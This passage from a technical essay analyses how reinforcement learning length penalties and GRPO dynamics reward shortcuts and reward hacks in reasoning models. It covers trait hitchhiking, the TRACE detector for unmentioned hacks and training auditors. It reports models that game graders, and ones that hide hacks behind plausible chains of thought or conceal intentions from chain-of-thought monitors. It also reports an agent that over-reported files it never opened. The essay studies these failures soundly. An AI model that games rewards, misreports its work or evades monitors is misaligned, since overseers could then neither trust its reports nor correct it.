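A better test is to make the model continue. On the puzzles where its reasoning gets shorter, researchers could prevent it from ending its chain of thought until it has used at least as many tokens as on the hardest puzzles it can solve. The extra text has to be real reasoning, since filler adds no serial steps. If accuracy stays near zero, stopping early didn't lower the model's accuracy. If accuracy rises, the model could have solved more puzzles than it did.

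Higher accuracy would still be consistent with explanations other than unwillingness. The model may have misjudged how much reasoning the puzzle needed, as Lawsen suspected, or learned in training that long answers score badly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the puzzle the same and vary what they tell the model about the reward, for example that length doesn't matter and only a complete solution counts. A model that then finishes the puzzle had the ability all along and was responding to an expected penalty. If it can finish when made to continue, but still stops early after training in which finishing reliably earned more reward, that would be evidence of effort aversion.

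## How reinforcement learning puts a price on length

Whether a model learns that long answers score badly depends on its reward. If the reward drops a little with every extra step or token, the shorter of two successful attempts gets a higher reward, so a quick shortcut beats a longer intended solution that it would otherwise tie with. Such penalties are older than language models, and engineers now use them to keep reasoning models from writing too much.

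### Step penalties and discounting

The oldest methods of penalizing length come from agents that move through mazes or play games. A *step penalty* subtracts a fixed amount for every action. *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step the agent takes before receiving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 if it is 10 steps away and 0.99^100, or about 0.37, if it is 100 steps away. A 10-step shortcut is therefore worth more than twice as much as a 100-step intended solution, even if both end in the same reward.

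Discounting has no effect on an attempt that fails, because there is no reward to discount. A step penalty adds up whether or not the agent succeeds, so it can make giving up the best policy. Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps and succeeds 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Trying then has an average return of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, while stopping at once has a return of 0.

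A discount of 0.99 would be far too steep for a chain of thought, where every token counts as a step. After 2,000 tokens, a reward of 1 would be worth about two billionths. The training settings listed in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) use a discount of 1 for the correct-answer reward, so discounting doesn't reduce that reward however late it arrives.

### The price of a token

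Engineers who want shorter answers from a language model usually add an explicit length penalty. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give a common form:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Here length is the number of tokens and γ is the price of each one. Suppose a model can make a 2,000-token attempt that is right 60% of the time or an 8,000-token attempt that is right 90% of the time. The average reward is the chance of being right times the reward for a correct answer of that length:

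| Price per token (γ) | 2,000 tokens, 60% right | 8,000 tokens, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.00002 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.00005 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.00008 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

At γ = 0.00005, both attempts earn a reward of 0.54. Any higher penalty favours the short attempt, even though it is wrong four times as often. The break-even penalty is lower when the extra tokens add less accuracy. If the short attempt were right 88% of the time, a penalty of about 0.000004 would be enough to favour it.

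The length penalty also limits how long a correct answer can be and still earn a reward. At γ = 0.00005 the limit is 20,000 tokens, and a longer correct answer scores lower than a wrong one.

The same calculation shows when checking an answer raises the average reward. Suppose a 2,000-token attempt is right 95% of the time, and a check adds 500 tokens. At γ = 0.00005, the check has to raise accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points to keep the average reward from falling. A check that corrects one answer in 50 adds only 2 points, so training would discourage it. A user who needs a correct answer would reasonably call skipping that check corner-cutting, but it is not effort aversion, because the check would have lowered the average reward.

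### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Many reasoning models train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential early reasoning model. Like the method in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle training, it compares several attempts at the same question and makes the tokens in the better ones more probable. Two divisions determine how strongly it does so:

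1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. This gives each attempt's *advantage*, which is positive for attempts that did better than average and negative for those that did worse.
2. It divides each attempt's contribution to training by the number of tokens in the attempt.

Dividing by the spread can turn a tiny length penalty into a strong training signal. Suppose all eight attempts at the prime-counting task pass the tests. Without a length penalty, they would leave the policy unchanged. Now suppose γ is 0.00005, four attempts copy the expected values in 50 tokens, and the other four implement the function in 500. The copies get a reward of 0.9975 and the implementations get 0.975. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training favours the shortcut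 as strongly as if the implementations had failed the tests.

Lowering the penalty may not help. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, consider a group of correct answers whose rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, where α is the strength of the penalty. The average reward is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer has a reward of 1, so its advantage is

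(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

and α cancels out. When Arora and Zanette trained a model with this division, its answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell sharply. They therefore compared each reward with the average of the others but did not divide by the spread.

*FrogNano* (2026) describes a different method, used to train a small coding agent. The method discards every group in which all attempts would score the same without the length penalty, so length affects training only in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail.

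### Short correct answers and long wrong ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division by length affects answers even when the reward contains no length penalty. If two correct answers have the same advantage, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, each token in the short one is reinforced ten times as strongly. If both answers are wrong, each token in the long one is discouraged only a tenth as strongly. Training therefore favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

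DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may explain part of the growth. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths questions with GRPO and with a corrected version that leaves out both divisions. Answers grew longer at first with both methods, but with GRPO they kept growing after reward gains had slowed. The corrected version prevented this, and on five maths benchmarks it also made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

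Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, a training method older than GRPO, and found the same problem in all of them. The code divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from the first stage of language-model training, where every text has the same fixed length and the division does no harm.

Other experiments support this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method that also divides by length produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), dividing by length made training unstable for a model whose answers to the same question varied widely in length, but not for one whose answers were more uniform in length. But the bias does not explain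 everything about how models learn from their mistakes. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained on only right answers and models trained on only wrong ones still performed differently with the corrected method.

### The main designs

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published the formula for one of its length penalties. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that answers grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which improved performance but made the model expensive to train and run. The Kimi team therefore compared the length of each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem:

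λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The team multiplied λ by a weight and added it to the reward for a correct answer. λ ranges from 0.5 for the shortest attempt to −0.5 for the longest. For wrong answers, the team counted λ only when it was negative, so a wrong answer could lose reward for being long but not gain any for being short. One weakness is that λ ignores absolute length, so the difference in λ between the shortest and longest attempts is the same whether their lengths differ by 10 tokens or 10,000.

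In early experiments, the length penalty could slow learning at the start of training, so the team added it later. To guard against reward hacking, they also removed questions that the model could guess correctly within eight tries without reasoning. The length penalty makes this precaution more important because a lucky guess is among the shortest possible correct answers.

Arora and Zanette also compare answers to the same question, but only the correct ones:

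reward = 1 − α · σ((length − average) / spread) if correct, and 0 if wrong

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The average and spread come from correct answers to the same question, so an answer to a hard problem does not lose reward merely for being longer than answers to easy problems. Since α is below 1, every correct answer, however long, gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

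Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under this reward still answers every question correctly, provided that each question has a correct response and the model can learn to give any response to any question. Taken literally, these strong assumptions imply that the best policy states every answer without reasoning, which a real model can do only if it has memorised the answer or can work it out in a single pass. When reasoning raises the chance of being right, as in the 60% and 90% example, a length penalty can still reduce accuracy.

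With a *token budget*, an answer that exceeds the limit gets no reward, but length below the limit doesn't affect the reward. FrogNano's reward falls more gradually. A successful attempt gets 1 if it uses up to N tokens and 1 − α·ln(n/N) if it uses more, where n is the number of tokens. Each doubling of length beyond N therefore lowers the reward by the same amount. If the agent solves the task but runs into a hard limit on time, turns or context, it gets 0.5. Failed attempts get 0 whatever their length, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early.

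Peng and colleagues reduce the length penalty on harder questions by multiplying it by the share of attempts that were correct. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the penalty has an eighth of its full strength. They also compare the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers.

### Savings and losses

Arora and Zanette trained two small models on 3,200 maths problems. With α = 0.1, the larger model (7 billion parameters) shortened its answers on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lost 1% in accuracy. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school students, α = 0.2 shortened its answers from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, with a 2% loss in accuracy. Answers shrank fastest at α = 0.4, but accuracy fell more. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers worked less well than cutting the model off at a token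 limit.

Some of the shortening would have happened without a penalty, since Arora and Zanette's models also produced fewer tokens after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on small sets of competition problems that it could solve only some of the time gave shorter answers as its accuracy rose. It is therefore fairer to compare training with a penalty to the same training without one. By that measure, a penalty with α = 0.2 cut tokens by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and by 22% on the harder AIME 2024.

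*Kimi k1.5* describes a separate training phase that combined the length penalty with a much lower token limit. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, using 3,272 tokens on average. The long-reasoning version scored 77.5%, but the penalty does not account for the whole difference because the short version started from a model chosen partly for its efficiency. Reinforcement learning achieved better accuracy relative to tokens used than the other methods the team tried, such as averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model.

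Peng and colleagues compared several designs on the same models. These are their results for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | GSM8K (grade school) | AIME 2025 (competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| No length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens |
| Fixed price per token | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens |
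| 4,000-token limit | 83.2%, 1,138 tokens | 25.2%, 8,879 tokens |
| Penalty adapted to difficulty | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |

The adapted penalty reduced token use here with almost no loss of accuracy. On a second model, DeepScaleR, it cut token use by 60% on GSM8K with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 31.1% to 29.8%. Small differences on AIME mean little because the competition has only 30 questions, so 1.5 percentage points is less than half a question.

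### Why the fixed price did badly

Peng and colleagues blame two faults. One is that a fixed length penalty ignores difficulty, so it cuts necessary reasoning on hard problems and leaves needless text on easy ones. When they removed the difficulty adjustment from their own method, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%.

But the fixed penalty was not too lenient on easy problems. Compared with training without a penalty, it cut tokens on GSM8K by 78% and accuracy by nine percentage points, a far larger loss of accuracy than on AIME. This may be because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. The fixed-penalty version used this division and the adapted version did not, and the division has its strongest effect when every attempt is correct, which happens mostly on easier questions. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the accuracy loss came from the fixed penalty itself.

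The other fault, which Peng and colleagues call the dilution of the length baseline, arises when a group contains wrong answers. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and average 4,000 tokens. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens is no longer than the average correct answer, so it should not be penalized for length. But the wrong answers add zeros to the group's average reward, so the formula in effect compares the answer's length with 1,000 tokens. At γ = 0.00005, this lowers its advantage from 0.75 to 0.60 before any division by the spread.

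The evidence for this fault is weaker. If the correct answers are equally long, GRPO's division cancels the effect, because it removes any factor that all the non-zero rewards share. And if dilution penalised correct answers too heavily, taking wrong answers out of the comparison should have made correct ones longer. But when Peng and colleagues put wrong answers back in, answers on AIME 2025 grew from 9,616 tokens to 11,111. Separating correct and wrong answers seems to save tokens, but perhaps not for the reason they give.

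### Pressures toward longer answers

Other parts of training reward length. Human graders tend to favour longer answers, and developers often train a *reward model* to predict what graders will prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that such models rely on length even after researchers balance the training data to remove the link between length and preference. The reward models had trouble learning from most examples, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The reward model itself has learned a shortcut, since length is much easier to extract from a text than quality.

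Researchers sometimes reward length on purpose. In one experiment in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a correct answer earned a reward of 2 if it was very short and 1 if it used the full length allowance, while a wrong answer earned −10 and 0 respectively. This encouraged the model to keep working on problems it had not solved, but also to fill the allowance when it could not solve them.

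Too much pressure in this direction causes *overthinking*. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes this as needlessly long and repetitive reasoning, even for trivial questions. When Arora and Zanette asked a DeepSeek model "How much is 1+1?", it wrote more than a page. One study in Zhu and Li's survey found that a model's first solution is usually correct and that later ones add little accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often than its base model did, but that answers with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

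These findings explain why engineers want a length penalty, but the penalty applies to useful checks as well as repetition. A check that confirms a correct answer leaves the reward for correctness unchanged, while its extra tokens lower the total reward. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, even with their method, too strong a penalty could lead models to skip necessary verification on very hard problems.

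A preference for longer answers and a penalty on length can also act on different parts of the output. Graders mainly read and reward the final answer, while a token penalty can cover the whole chain of thought. If both apply, a model could score best by doing little work and reporting on it at length. That would fit the agent that opened 11 of 80 files and then reported in full on all 80, although nobody has traced its behaviour to a particular reward.

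### Commercial models

The Kimi k1.5 report is unusually specific about how a commercial developer penalized length, but it describes a model from early 2025. Newer products show that developers control length, but not how they do it. Kimi launched its K3 model in July 2026 with maximum thinking effort as the default and announced that low- and high-effort modes would follow. Zhu and Li list eight models, from companies including Anthropic, Alibaba and Nvidia, that can adapt or switch off their reasoning. Developers can build such modes with a length penalty, selected training examples or instructions in the prompt.

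Anthropic attributed complaints about Claude Code in April 2026 partly to an attempt to make the model more concise, according to Nolan. This is evidence that trying to make a deployed model more concise can lead it to do less than users want, but it doesn't show that a length penalty in reinforcement learning was the cause.

### Does brevity carry over?

A length penalty explains corner-cutting on the tasks where it applied, but it can explain corner-cutting elsewhere only if the model learned a general habit of brevity. There is some evidence of this within mathematics. Peng and colleagues trained only on competition problems, yet the fixed penalty had its largest effect on grade-school problems, where the model wrote 421 tokens instead of 1,921 and made more mistakes.

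A model's habits about how much to write can also override instructions. Zhu and Li cite studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning often kept reasoning when told to go straight to the answer, while models trained on examples complied. The models that kept reasoning wrote too much, but a habit of writing too little might be just as persistent.

It is unknown whether penalising long maths answers makes a model read fewer files or stop partway through a list. Most of the training methods in Zhu and Li's survey used small models and tested them mainly on mathematics. Wang and colleagues measured a preference for avoiding tedious tasks, but it did not look like a general habit of saving tokens, so it does not answer the question either.

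Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on maths problems with different length penalties, then giving every copy the same 80 files to review. If the copies trained with stronger penalties opened fewer files, the habit would have carried over to a task with no length penalty. Researchers could then train those copies further, rewarding only complete reviews, to see whether the habit was easy to correct or had become effort aversion.

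## How reinforcement learning finds reward hacks and reinforces them

A length penalty gives a short reward hack a better score than a longer intended solution, but training can also favor hacks without one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If a hack appears in the model's attempts more often than the intended solution, it gets more reinforcement, even when both earn the same reward. The model can then seem to be avoiding work, even though the reward doesn't penalize effort.

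### Long routes fail more often

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt. A 5-step hack then succeeds in 59% of attempts (0.9^5), while a 50-step intended solution succeeds in 0.5% (0.9^50). In groups of eight attempts, a model that tried only the hack would succeed at least once in nearly every group, while one that tried only the intended solution would do so in 4% of groups. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same question, so it would learn nothing from the other 96%, where all eight attempts fail.

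The gap depends heavily on how reliable the model is:

| Chance of getting a step right | 5-step hack succeeds | 50-step solution succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 99% shrinks the hack's advantage from a factor of 115 to 1.6. A better model should therefore find the intended solution to a given task more easily. But developers also give better models longer tasks, and at 99% reliability per step, a 500-step solution succeeds only 0.7% of the time. This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their mistakes, because a wrong step doesn't always ruin their attempt.

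### The common solution gets the bigger push

A small model of training shows what happens next. The policy gives each option i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula, which language models also use to choose tokens:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

To raise the average reward, gradient ascent (gradient descent in the opposite direction) changes each score in proportion to

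p_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the reward for option i and r̄ is the current average reward. The first factor is there because training learns about an option only when the policy samples it. The second is the option's advantage over the average.

Suppose the policy samples a hack 1% of the time and the intended solution 0.1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.011. The update toward the hack is 0.01 × (1 − 0.011) = 0.00989, and the update toward the intended solution is 0.001 × (1 − 0.011) = 0.000989. The update toward the hack is ten times as large, although the two rewards are equal.

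The lead then grows, because each update also raises the hack's probability and with it the next update. If we treat all failures as one option and follow the average update without sampling noise, the policy develops like this:

| Average reward | Hack | Intended solution | Hacks per intended solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 1% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 49% | 0.58% | 86 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.35% | 256 |
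| 0.99 | 99% | 0.12% | about 850 |

At first the intended solution becomes more likely too, because it and the hack both succeed and take probability from the failures. After the average reward passes about 0.5, the hack starts taking probability from the intended solution as well. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of behaviour "rich-get-richer".

Learning also stalls for both options once the average reward is high. At an average of 0.99, a success is only 0.01 better than average, so the intended solution is reinforced about 85 times more weakly than at the start. With GRPO, 92% of groups of eight would consist entirely of successes and leave the policy unchanged. In the remaining groups, a hack and an intended solution get the same advantage, so the rare intended solution still cannot catch up. An engineer who watched only the reward would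 think training had gone very well, even though most of the successes were hacks.

Rewarding the intended solution slightly more than the hack changes little at the start. If the hack earned 0.9 instead of 1, its first update would still be nine times as large as the intended solution's. The difference matters later, when the average reward approaches 0.9 and the hack is no longer reinforced, while the intended solution still beats the average. But when the intended solution is sampled only 0.1% of the time, few groups contain one, so training may end before it replaces the hack.

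Training on more varied tasks could help a rare strategy that works in many of them. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which enough variety in training made up for a strategy's low starting probability. The paper deals with models that reason about how to get reward, but the same logic should hold for other strategies that carry over between tasks. In the example above, the intended solution is initially ten times rarer than the hack. If it relied on a skill that worked in more than ten times as many tasks, and each success strengthened that skill everywhere, it could receive more reinforcement in total than the hack. Variety helps only against hacks that work in just a few tasks. Copying expected values from visible tests works in every task that has such tests, so adding more of those tasks would reinforce the hack as well.

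### Traits that spread along with reward

Training can also spread behaviour that earns no reward by itself. When a Soviet geneticist bred foxes only for tameness, the foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a similar effect in language models. In the paper, a *trait* is a property of a model's answers, and it hitchhikes if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it.

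To calculate the change, they compare the policy before and after an update. For a prompt x and an answer a, let s be the trait score, such as the number of tokens in the answer. Let ω be the answer's new probability divided by its old one, so an answer that has become 3% more probable has ω = 1.03. The average trait score T then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe how traits change under natural selection. The first term, *selection*, is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if answers with high trait scores tend to become more probable. The second term, *transmission*, accounts for changes in an answer's own trait score. It is zero for length, because a 500-token answer has 500 tokens whichever version of the model produces it. It can be nonzero for traits that researchers measure in a model's internal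 activity, since an update can change how the model represents the same text.

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1 before and after the update, so only differences between answers to the same question contribute to the selection term. Easy questions may have both short answers and high rewards, but that pattern alone doesn't make a model's answers shorter.

The equation follows from the definitions and holds for any update, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can still show whether a limited sample of answers gives a good estimate of the selection term, and which traits training spreads. Soubki and colleagues first used a policy small enough to calculate everything exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave each answer a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but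 had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control condition had no suggestion. Each run had 100 updates. To measure how far the model followed suggestions, the researchers gave it 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked whether its answers changed to match.

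Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. In the other runs, the suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it earns no extra reward. In every condition, the estimate from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 on average.

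In the 50% condition, the model learned a shortcut even though another solution could earn more. Always following the suggestion earns an average reward of 0.5, while doing the arithmetic correctly would earn 1. The model may have been unable to do the arithmetic reliably, because it had to reply with a single letter and couldn't write out any steps. Following the suggestion could have been the best policy it was able to find.

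Soubki and colleagues distinguish trait hitchhiking from reward hacking, but this experiment is a borderline case. Following a fairly reliable suggestion was a way to earn reward, whereas floppy ears didn't make a fox tame. The small artificial policy is a purer example of hitchhiking because its trait had no effect on the reward.

A third experiment tracked 15 internal features of the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates on grade-school maths problems. To rule out transmission, the researchers measured the features in layer 12 and trained only later layers. Estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, but accuracy kept improving.

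### Brevity as a hitchhiker

The same equation can show when a model's answers will become shorter. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question take 500 tokens and half take 2,500, for an average of 1,500. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each update change an attempt's probability by a tenth of the difference between its reward and the average reward:

ω = 1 + 0.1 · (r − r̄)

The change in average length is then 0.1 · Cov(r, length). If the reward is 1 for passing minus a price per token, this gives three instructive cases:

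| Short attempts that pass | Long attempts that pass | Price per token | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0 | +10 tokens |
| 60% | 80% | 0.0002 | −10 tokens |
| 100%, using a hack | 80% | 0 | −10 tokens |

In the first case, longer attempts earn more reward, so training makes attempts longer. In the second, a length penalty reverses the effect. The third has no length penalty, but the short attempts use a hack that always passes, so reinforcing the hack also reduces average length, by exactly as much as in the second case.

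Someone who saw only that the model was writing less could not tell the second and third cases apart. Removing the length penalty would solve the problem in the second case but do nothing in the third, where the grader needs fixing.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem of finding the cause. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. They are mainly concerned with misaligned behaviour, and they want interventions to address its root cause and measurements to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the discussion.

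The Price equation alone can't provide this, because ω combines everything that an update did. It also can't forecast a training run, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a method of accounting.

### Measuring hidden effort

If hacks are easier than the tasks they replace, unusually low effort could be a sign of hacking. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a detector called TRACE on this assumption. It targets hacks that a model doesn't mention. The model's chain of thought looks like an honest solution, but the answer comes from a loophole, so a reader can't tell from the text or its length how little work the model needed.

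TRACE measures how early in the chain of thought the model could already have collected its reward:

1. Cut the chain of thought off at several points, each a certain percentage of the way through.
2. Make the model answer immediately at each cut. For maths problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers per cut. For code, they sampled one program.
3. Calculate the average reward at each cut, using the same flawed grader as in training.
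4. Plot the reward against the percentage of the text that the model had written, and take the area under the curve as the score.

If a model never gets the reward before writing 80% of its reasoning and always gets it afterward, the area is 0.2. If that point comes at 10%, the area is 0.9. Wang and colleagues flagged an answer as a hack if its area exceeded the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

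Datta and colleagues used similar cuts to find when a model's answer stops changing. TRACE measures reward instead, which matters when the grader accepts many wrong answers. A model that exploits such a grader may give a different wrong answer at every cut, but it earns the reward each time.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues put loopholes into maths and coding tasks. Some prompts contained the correct answer, and some graders accepted a broad class of wrong answers. They trained one copy of a model with the loophole and another without it, and counted the first as a hacking model once it earned more reward than the second. To identify individual hacks when the prompt contained the right answer, they replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. When the grader was too lenient, they regraded the model's answer with a correct grader.

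For comparison, the researchers had a larger language model check the chains of thought for signs of hacking. This monitor had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for code, while the models under test had at most 14 billion. The researchers reported that their own method improved on the monitor's F1 score by more than 65% in maths and more than 30% in coding. F1 combines the share of hacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

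In one test, researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on tasks with leaked answers, then gave it tasks both with and without the leak. On maths, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only some of the training tasks had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8 after the model had learned to hack.

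The scores can also help engineers find a loophole they don't know about. Wang and colleagues sorted a model's responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished them. It correctly identified the leaked answers in the prompts, but failed to do so when the responses were grouped by the monitor's verdicts instead.

### Does hacking save effort?

These results show that the hacking models needed little of their reasoning to get the reward, but not that they learned to hack in order to reason less. During training, the length of their chains of thought changed much as it did in models with no loophole. They kept writing text they didn't need, so learning the hack did not also make them briefer in this case. The Price equation suggests a possible reason. If a hack works equally well in short and long attempts, reward no longer varies with length, so training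 doesn't select for shorter text.

KL divergence rose similarly in both kinds of model. It measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point by comparing the probabilities that the two versions give to the same text. Hacking was therefore not a result of the policy drifting instead of learning. Training still has to change the weights to make a hack habitual, even though the model may need little reasoning each time it uses one.

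In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues made the hack take more work. The prompt contained a small calculation of one, two or three steps that led to the answer, instead of the answer itself. The more steps the calculation had, the longer a model with 7 billion parameters took to learn the hack, but it eventually earned a reward close to 1 in every version.

Adding steps to the hack delayed it but did not prevent it. Wang and colleagues see this as support for their view that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to explore than the task. The result also fits the sampling account, in which a hack with more steps succeeds less often at first and so takes longer to spread. But even a three-step calculation was probably easier than most of the problems, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the hack is harder than the task.

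Policy-gradient training can favour a hack even when it takes more work than the intended solution. Suppose a hack takes 20 steps, such as searching files for information about the grader, and the model has practised them enough to get each one right 95% of the time. The intended solution takes only 5 steps, but they are unfamiliar and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The hack then succeeds in 36% of attempts and the intended solution in 8%. If the model tries both equally often, training initially favours the hack by more than four to one.

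TRACE could miss such a hack, because the model would earn the reward only near the end of its reasoning. Reading the chain of thought may work better. When a leaked answer required calculation, the models tended to write it down, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor caught more of the hacks. For complex loopholes, Wang and colleagues suggest asking the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of answering at once, but they did not test this.

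The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when an honest solution takes little effort. A model that solves an easy problem immediately and then writes a page of unnecessary reasoning will get a high TRACE score. Multiple-choice questions can also inflate the score, because the model can often guess the answer from the options. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how much ordinary overthinking raises scores on tasks without loopholes, and adjusting the threshold accordingly.

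The choice of threshold assumes that the model did not hack before reinforcement learning, but a capable model may notice a leaked answer without that training. This would raise the threshold and hide later hacks. The method also cannot be used if a model stops writing a chain of thought, as the smallest one did in one of the coding tests, because there is no reasoning to cut.

### Changing the rewards and the tasks

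In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, when suggestions were right at most a quarter of the time, the model did not learn to follow them. The reward stayed the same, and only the tasks changed, so that the shortcut no longer predicted success. The changed tasks resemble the counterexamples that helped classifiers.

Changes to the reward can help when nobody can check the result automatically. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that questions other models to discover hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation separately. One reward measured how concerning the findings were, and another measured whether the auditor had found a behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to hack both rewards by producing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

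Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, which gave a more robust reward. One plausible reason is that an empty claim looks less convincing next to an investigation that contains real evidence. An auditor trained only on targets with hidden behaviours can still learn to report one every time, so they had to include targets without planted behaviours to keep false alarms rare.

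In the best version, half of the training served this purpose. The auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The realism of its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0 on the researchers' scale, although the reward did not score realism separately. This could be a useful case of trait hitchhiking, or the judge may have rated realistic investigations higher when it compared them.

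Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, but have not tested it:

new reward = task reward − λ · trait score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Penalizing a hack requires detecting it, and the softmax example shows roughly how accurate the detector must be. Suppose the grader detects 90% of hacks and gives them 0. The hack's average reward falls to 0.1, but the policy still samples it ten times as often as the intended solution, so the first updates reinforce the two about equally. Once the policy's average reward rises above 0.1, the hack earns less than average and training begins to suppress it. A grader that misses one hack in ten can therefore be good enough if the misses are random and the policy samples the intended solution often enough to raise the average.

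The misses may not stay random, though, because if a detector recognises one form of a hack and overlooks another, training reinforces the one it overlooks. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to hide their intentions after a chain-of-thought monitor's verdict became part of the reward. They expect the same to happen if TRACE is used this way. A model that lost reward for a high TRACE score could learn to hack only at the end of a full chain of thought, which would make it look as if it had worked out the answer.

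Closing a loophole also leaves the intended solution as rare as it was. If the policy samples that solution 0.1% of the time, the first success takes a thousand attempts on average. Training on examples of good solutions before reinforcement learning, or starting with easier tasks, should raise that rate. In the softmax example, this could remove the hack's advantage without changing the grader. If the policy sampled the intended solution 10% of the time and the hack still 1%, the first updates would favour the intended solution by ten to one.

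## Which goal is learned when a cheap one fits the training equally well

An agent can learn a shortcut in its goal as well as in how it pursues that goal. If the coin in a video game is always at the end of the level, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end earn the same reward. Training may then produce whichever goal is easier to learn.

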